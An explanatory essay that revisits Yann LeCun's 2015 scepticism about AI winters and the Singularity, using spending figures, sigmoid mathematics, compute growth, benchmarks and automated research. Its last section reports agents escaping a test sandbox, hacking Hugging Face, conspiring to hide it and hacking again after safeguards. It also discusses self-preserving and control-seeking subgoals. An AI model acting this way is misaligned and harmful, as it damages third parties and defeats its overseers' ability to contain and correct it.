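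Others made similar mistakes. Jordan told Fortune (2017) that there was "way too much hype" about chatbots and that human language was too complex for deep learning to master. Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, expected the field to "hit the wall" soon (Changelog, *Facebook's AI chief says the field will soon ‘hit the wall’*). He told WIRED in 2019 that nobody could afford an experiment costing nine or ten figures, but Sam Altman later said that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train.

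In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus called another AI winter one of the biggest risks of hype, but he did not predict one.

The optimists had the better argument at the time. MacWright quotes Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, who said there would be no new winter because companies were already using AI in production and seeing great returns. Search engines and social networks depended on AI. Google would have lost income if it had dropped machine learning, whereas a funder in 1973 could cancel robot research without losing any.

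Spending since then has gone far beyond anything in the earlier booms. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives their plans for 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
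|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |

That is up to $740 billion, or about 80% more than in 2025. Not all of it pays for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but these figures show no sign of an AI winter.

### What the missing winter shows

The decade after the interview didn't test LeCun's claim about hype and AI winters. In his account, a winter follows when people fail to deliver. Hype grew enormously and no winter came, but the field also delivered a great deal. Language models write software and prove theorems, and customers pay for them.

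LeCun's explanation would be impossible to test if every winter were taken as proof that people failed to deliver, and every year without one as proof that they delivered. The years from 2018 to 2021 are a better test, because the best-known promises had failed by then and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Funders pulled out of projects that had disappointed, such as the driverless-car unit that Uber gave up in 2020, but they did not abandon deep learning as a whole. LeCun's explanation therefore seems to work for a single application, while a field with many commercial uses can survive several such failures. Even within driving, Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

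### Whether the boom could still end in a bust

The case for a bust rests on the gap between what companies have promised to spend and what they earn. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, which is small for a company growing so fast. But quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, covering that sum would take all of the company's revenue for 13 years, leaving nothing for other expenses. The company does not have to pay it all at once, and the sum would look manageable after another year or two of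 rapid growth, but not if growth stalled.

Relying on a few funders adds to the risk. MacWright warned in 2018 that when money comes from few sources, "only a few people have to change their minds" for an industry to collapse. He was comparing the technology giants with the government agencies that had paid for most early AI research. Four companies now plan to spend most of a trillion dollars in a single year, and each watches what the others do.

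At a Financial Times conference in November 2025, LeCun said that the investment in software and infrastructure was justified, and in that sense not a bubble, because language models would support many useful products. He did see a bubble in the belief that they would reach human-level intelligence. Two months later he warned in the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to Courant Institute's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). He has a commercial interest in this view, since AMI Labs is pursuing a different approach. The two statements are compatible, because a method can fall short of human intelligence and still earn back its cost. Whether investors feel cheated will depend on whether they expected useful products or human-level intelligence.

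A fall in share prices would become an AI winter only if laboratories lost funding for experiments and researchers left or stopped training students. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022 and the company laid off 11,000 people, yet it released Llama, the first of its widely used language models, in February 2023. Research can also be out of favour while share prices rise, as neural networks were during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

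That could happen more easily now than in 2015. Companies that need investors to pay for their computers do much of the most expensive research, and universities could not take over experiments on that scale. But a crash would leave behind data centres that others could rent cheaply, and much research needs far less computing than the largest models. LeCun sounds unworried about demand for researchers. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026) that April, he said that industry wanted more people with doctorates and that research was becoming "more and more crucial to economic expansion".

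## The case against the Singularity

LeCun expected progress in AI to slow eventually, even if funders never lost patience. When Gomes asked why the Singularity was so popular in Silicon Valley, LeCun said he was "kind of puzzled by that phenomenon" and gave his argument about sigmoids. He added, in the part of the exchange that Rough Type reproduces, "I'm an optimist, but I'm also a realist." He described Kurzweil as a futurist who sold a lot of books and some fairly innovative products.

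LeCun was more careful about the future itself, and refused to rule out downloading minds into computers because technology was advancing "at an accelerating pace". A sigmoid also accelerates until its inflection point, so this need not be a concession to Kurzweil. It does imply that LeCun thought at least half of technology's growth was still to come.

### Gershenfeld's essay

Gershenfeld, the source of the remark about sigmoids, directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms. His short essay for the website Edge, *Yes, But* (2015), describes how a new technology's first doublings go unnoticed because the totals are small. Later doublings look like a revolution, although the growth has been a straight line on a logarithmic scale all along. He wrote that limits to growth usually set in at about that time, and "the extreme hopes and fears disappear".

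Gershenfeld then made a stronger claim than LeCun did: "That's what we're now living through with AI." If he meant that the limits were close in 2015, he was wrong. LeCun thought researchers were missing some basic principles of intelligence, whereas Gershenfeld suspected that there was no secret and that intelligence was "a collection of really good hacks".

LeCun had used the argument a year earlier in an interview with Piatetsky, without mentioning Gershenfeld. He compared research to driving in thick fog. A new technique feels like an open highway, but it may turn out to be a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He added that the Singularity "assumes more than an exponential, it assumes an asymptote", and that futurists leave out friction.

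### What Kurzweil predicted

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, set out the idea of the Singularity in 1993 and expected superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030, according to *When Is the Singularity?* (Markoff, 2016). Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* dates machines matching human intelligence to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045. Markoff traces the forecast to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reports that most AI researchers doubted it, so LeCun was in the majority.

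Kurzweil argued that each technology follows a sigmoid, but that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens. Computers moved from electromechanical switches to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the computing that a dollar could buy grew exponentially throughout. Better technology also helps engineers design the next generation, which he thought would speed up progress further.

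LeCun's parking lot metaphor is compatible with one technology succeeding another, because he told Piatetsky that researchers would find "something else" after each wave. He and Kurzweil disagree about whether the next technology will arrive on time. Kurzweil's evidence is that new technologies have repeatedly done so in computing hardware. LeCun could reply that they have often been late in AI, where neural networks spent two long periods out of favour.

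### The mathematics of a sigmoid

Three equations distinguish the cases LeCun had in mind. In each, x is the level of some technology and dx/dt is how fast it rises.

| Equation | Result |
|---|---|
| dx/dt = kx | An exponential: x doubles at regular intervals but is never infinite |
| dx/dt = kx² | An asymptote: x becomes infinite on a particular date |
| dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L) | A sigmoid: x levels off at the ceiling L |

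The x/L term in the last equation represents friction. It hardly matters while x is small, and it stops growth when x reaches L. The second equation describes a technology that speeds up its own improvement so much that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. LeCun was right that nothing physical can follow that equation forever, but the Singularity doesn't require infinite growth. An ordinary exponential would be enough if it carried machines far beyond human ability before flattening.

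The third equation has the solution

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential g(t) = L exp(k(t − t₀)). The gap between them is

(g − f) / g = f / L

so the curve falls below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that it has reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling times left until the inflection |
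|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Few measurements of technology are accurate to 1%, so someone more than six doublings from the inflection cannot see it in the data. This supports LeCun against anyone who treats a smooth exponential as proof that there is no limit, but it equally weakens any claim to know that the limit is near.

If the ceiling were 1,000 times higher and early growth were the same, the inflection point would come about ten doublings later, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a doubling every two years, that is 20 years. LeCun never estimated the ceiling, so his argument shows that growth will end but not when. It also doesn't show whether the ceiling is above or below human ability. Chess programs, whose ceiling is perfect play, were beating world champions long before they came near it.

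### LeCun's own estimate: 2045, with a question mark

A year after the interview, in his inaugural lecture in Paris, LeCun estimated how far computers were from the brain. He took 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, and an average of 10 signals a second through each synapse:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations per second

The brain runs on about 25 watts, while a fast graphics processor of the time managed 8 × 10¹² operations per second on 500 watts. LeCun put the gap at a factor of 10,000, then raised it to "more like 1 million" because synapses are complicated. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, which would take 30 years under Moore's law if each doubling takes 18 months. His slide therefore gave the date as "2045?", the year Kurzweil predicted for the Singularity. With Markoff's figure of two years per doubling, the date would have been about 2055.

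LeCun listed his reservations on the next slide. Moore's law might not last that long, computing power was "not the whole story", and researchers still had to understand the principles of learning.

The estimate was for a single processor, and companies closed the gap much sooner by buying many of them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia chips that could each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, although at lower precision than the processor on LeCun's slide. Together they could perform about 10²⁰, more than ten times his higher figure for the brain. No machine with all the abilities of a person appeared, which supports his point that computing power alone is not enough. Moore's law also slowed down, as he and Markoff expected, but this mattered less because spending and specialised chips more than made up for it.

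### Growth in computing power

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Moore's law alone would give about 1.4-fold. At 3.3-fold a year, capacity grows more than 100-fold in four years. So even if growth stopped tomorrow, capacity in 2022 would have been less than 1% of its ceiling, and nobody could have detected then that growth would level off.

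According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), growth in the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onwards. Growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year unless sales growth picks up again.

The growth rate of chip sales, measured on a logarithmic scale, has fallen by about half. This is probably because 2023 was exceptional, as companies rushed to buy chips after the success of ChatGPT, and growth then settled at a lower but still very fast rate. The growth rate of LeCun's sigmoid also halves by the inflection point, but if sales had been following a single sigmoid, they would have been almost flat by 2026. Instead they rose about tenfold between early 2024 and the middle of 2026.

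The rate of growth also depends on what is measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The economic and physical limits LeCun described are still visible. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing. That supply can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Ten years at that rate would multiply annual sales by more than 9,000, and someone would have to pay for the chips and supply the electricity.

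### Test scores and theorems

Computing power is only an input, so the results deserve more weight. Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it introduced the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

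A percentage score has to level off whatever happens to ability. A common model of test scores is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

where a is the ability of whoever takes the test and d is the difficulty of the questions. This is a sigmoid too. If ability rises in equal steps from 3 below the difficulty to 3 above it, the scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The score seems to take off and then stall, while ability rises steadily throughout. The rise on Tier 4 shows that models improved enormously in 14 months, but neither the rapid climb nor the coming plateau reveals whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

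Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests, and it has no maximum score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, higher than the earlier trend predicted. One model above the trend doesn't prove that progress is accelerating, but the index shows no sign of a ceiling.

An unsolved problem is a harder test than any benchmark because the answer can't be in the training data. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician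 just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

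Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Although the AI did not work alone, the proof shows that any ceiling on AI's ability in mathematics is higher than most mathematicians would have guessed in 2015. In Seoul that October, LeCun had already said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park Ji-eun's Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026).

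### AI that does AI research

Proving theorems doesn't by itself make AI better at proving theorems. The Singularity depends on a loop in which AI improves AI, and the best public evidence of this comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

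The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The researchers who used agents most spent up to $23,000 a day on them.

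This is real feedback, of a kind that hardly existed in 2015. How much it speeds up research is another matter. Suppose agents could do 46% of all the work instantly, which is far more than OpenAI reported. People would still need 54% of the original time for the rest, so research would go

1 / 0.54 = 1.85

times as fast. The speed-up becomes dramatic only when agents can do nearly everything: at 99% it would be 100-fold. OpenAI makes a similar point in its September report, where it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. People there still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

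Faster research is also not enough for runaway growth, because discoveries may get harder to make. A rough way to put it is

dA/dt = cAʳ

where A is the ability of AI systems and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress after allowing for the growing difficulty. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and above 1 it heads for the asymptote that LeCun ridiculed. OpenAI's figures show that the feedback exists, but they don't measure r. Computing power grew quickly over the same months, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the agents' own work.

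LeCun's scepticism is therefore still tenable on this point, though it needs better support than a remark about sigmoids. He offered some in 2026, when he and Manyika wrote that AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs and that scientists will direct it for a long time, as a professor directs doctoral students. OpenAI's agents fit that description today, but they won't for much longer if the company reaches its goal for 2028.

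### Whether there was reason to worry

LeCun's view that there was "no reason to worry about it just now" was sensible for mind uploading in 2015 and still is. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A wiring map is far from a working copy, and the human brain has 85 billion neurons, according to LeCun's slide.

LeCun later took a similar view of dangerous AI. In 2017 he told Castellanos that human-level machines were decades away and that robots turning on humanity was even less likely. "Decades" means at least 2037, so the estimate can't have failed yet. But LeCun had also told Gomes that people with the resources of Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg have to think about technology 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, including the Singularity and questions of ethics. If they have to think that far ahead, the fact that the Singularity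 is distant is not, by itself, a good reason for everyone else to ignore it.

By October 2026 his reason had changed. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" referred to a more immediate matter, a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and considered such incidents "totally preventable". He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" for his warnings.

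In 2015 and 2017, LeCun based his case on intelligent machines being far off. Now he argues mainly that competent engineers can control the machines that exist. His case depends more heavily on this second argument than it did on the first, because the July attack showed that machines can be dangerous before they reach human-level intelligence. It came from systems that he considers less capable than animals at planning.

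"Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, agrees with much of that description and finds it frightening. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton says that the main concern of current systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He says a system told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, although he thinks a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. He worries more about subgoals that are useful for almost any task, such as staying in operation and taking control. He also says that the agents in the July attack conspired to hide what they were doing, which is hard to attribute to a poorly secured sandbox.

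Hinton warned in September that Congress might have only a year left to act. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in Science that he co-wrote with Bengio, argued that safety research and regulation were lagging and should not wait until the risks were certain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared waiting to seeing an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years and deciding that it is too early to do anything. They argue that when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as how far away the danger is, so if the danger is 20 years away and preparation takes 20 years, work should start now.

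Some early safety work would have been useful, although a lot of it might have addressed machines that no one ever built, since nobody in 2015 knew that the most capable systems would be language models. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described systems that satisfy the letter of their goals in ways their designers never wanted. Funding a few dozen researchers to work on such problems would have cost very little compared with what companies were already spending on AI.

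LeCun's sigmoid argument doesn't help him here either, because someone who can't say how high the ceiling is, or when growth will slow, has reason to prepare for several possibilities, including an early one. Gershenfeld, who supplied the argument, thought that asking whether thinking machines are dangerous was "prudent, as it is for any technology".

In Seoul, LeCun said that AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft, given proper safety standards, and that it improves too gradually for a superhuman system to appear suddenly. Gradual progress would help, since engineers could learn from small failures. But OpenAI's record of doing so is not reassuring. Ma reports that some of its agents' further hacks took place after the company had added safeguards in response to the July attack. And jets are safe largely because regulators make manufacturers test them before they carry passengers.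 Hinton wants independent evaluators to test AI models in a similar way, and compares this to the US government's checks on new drugs.
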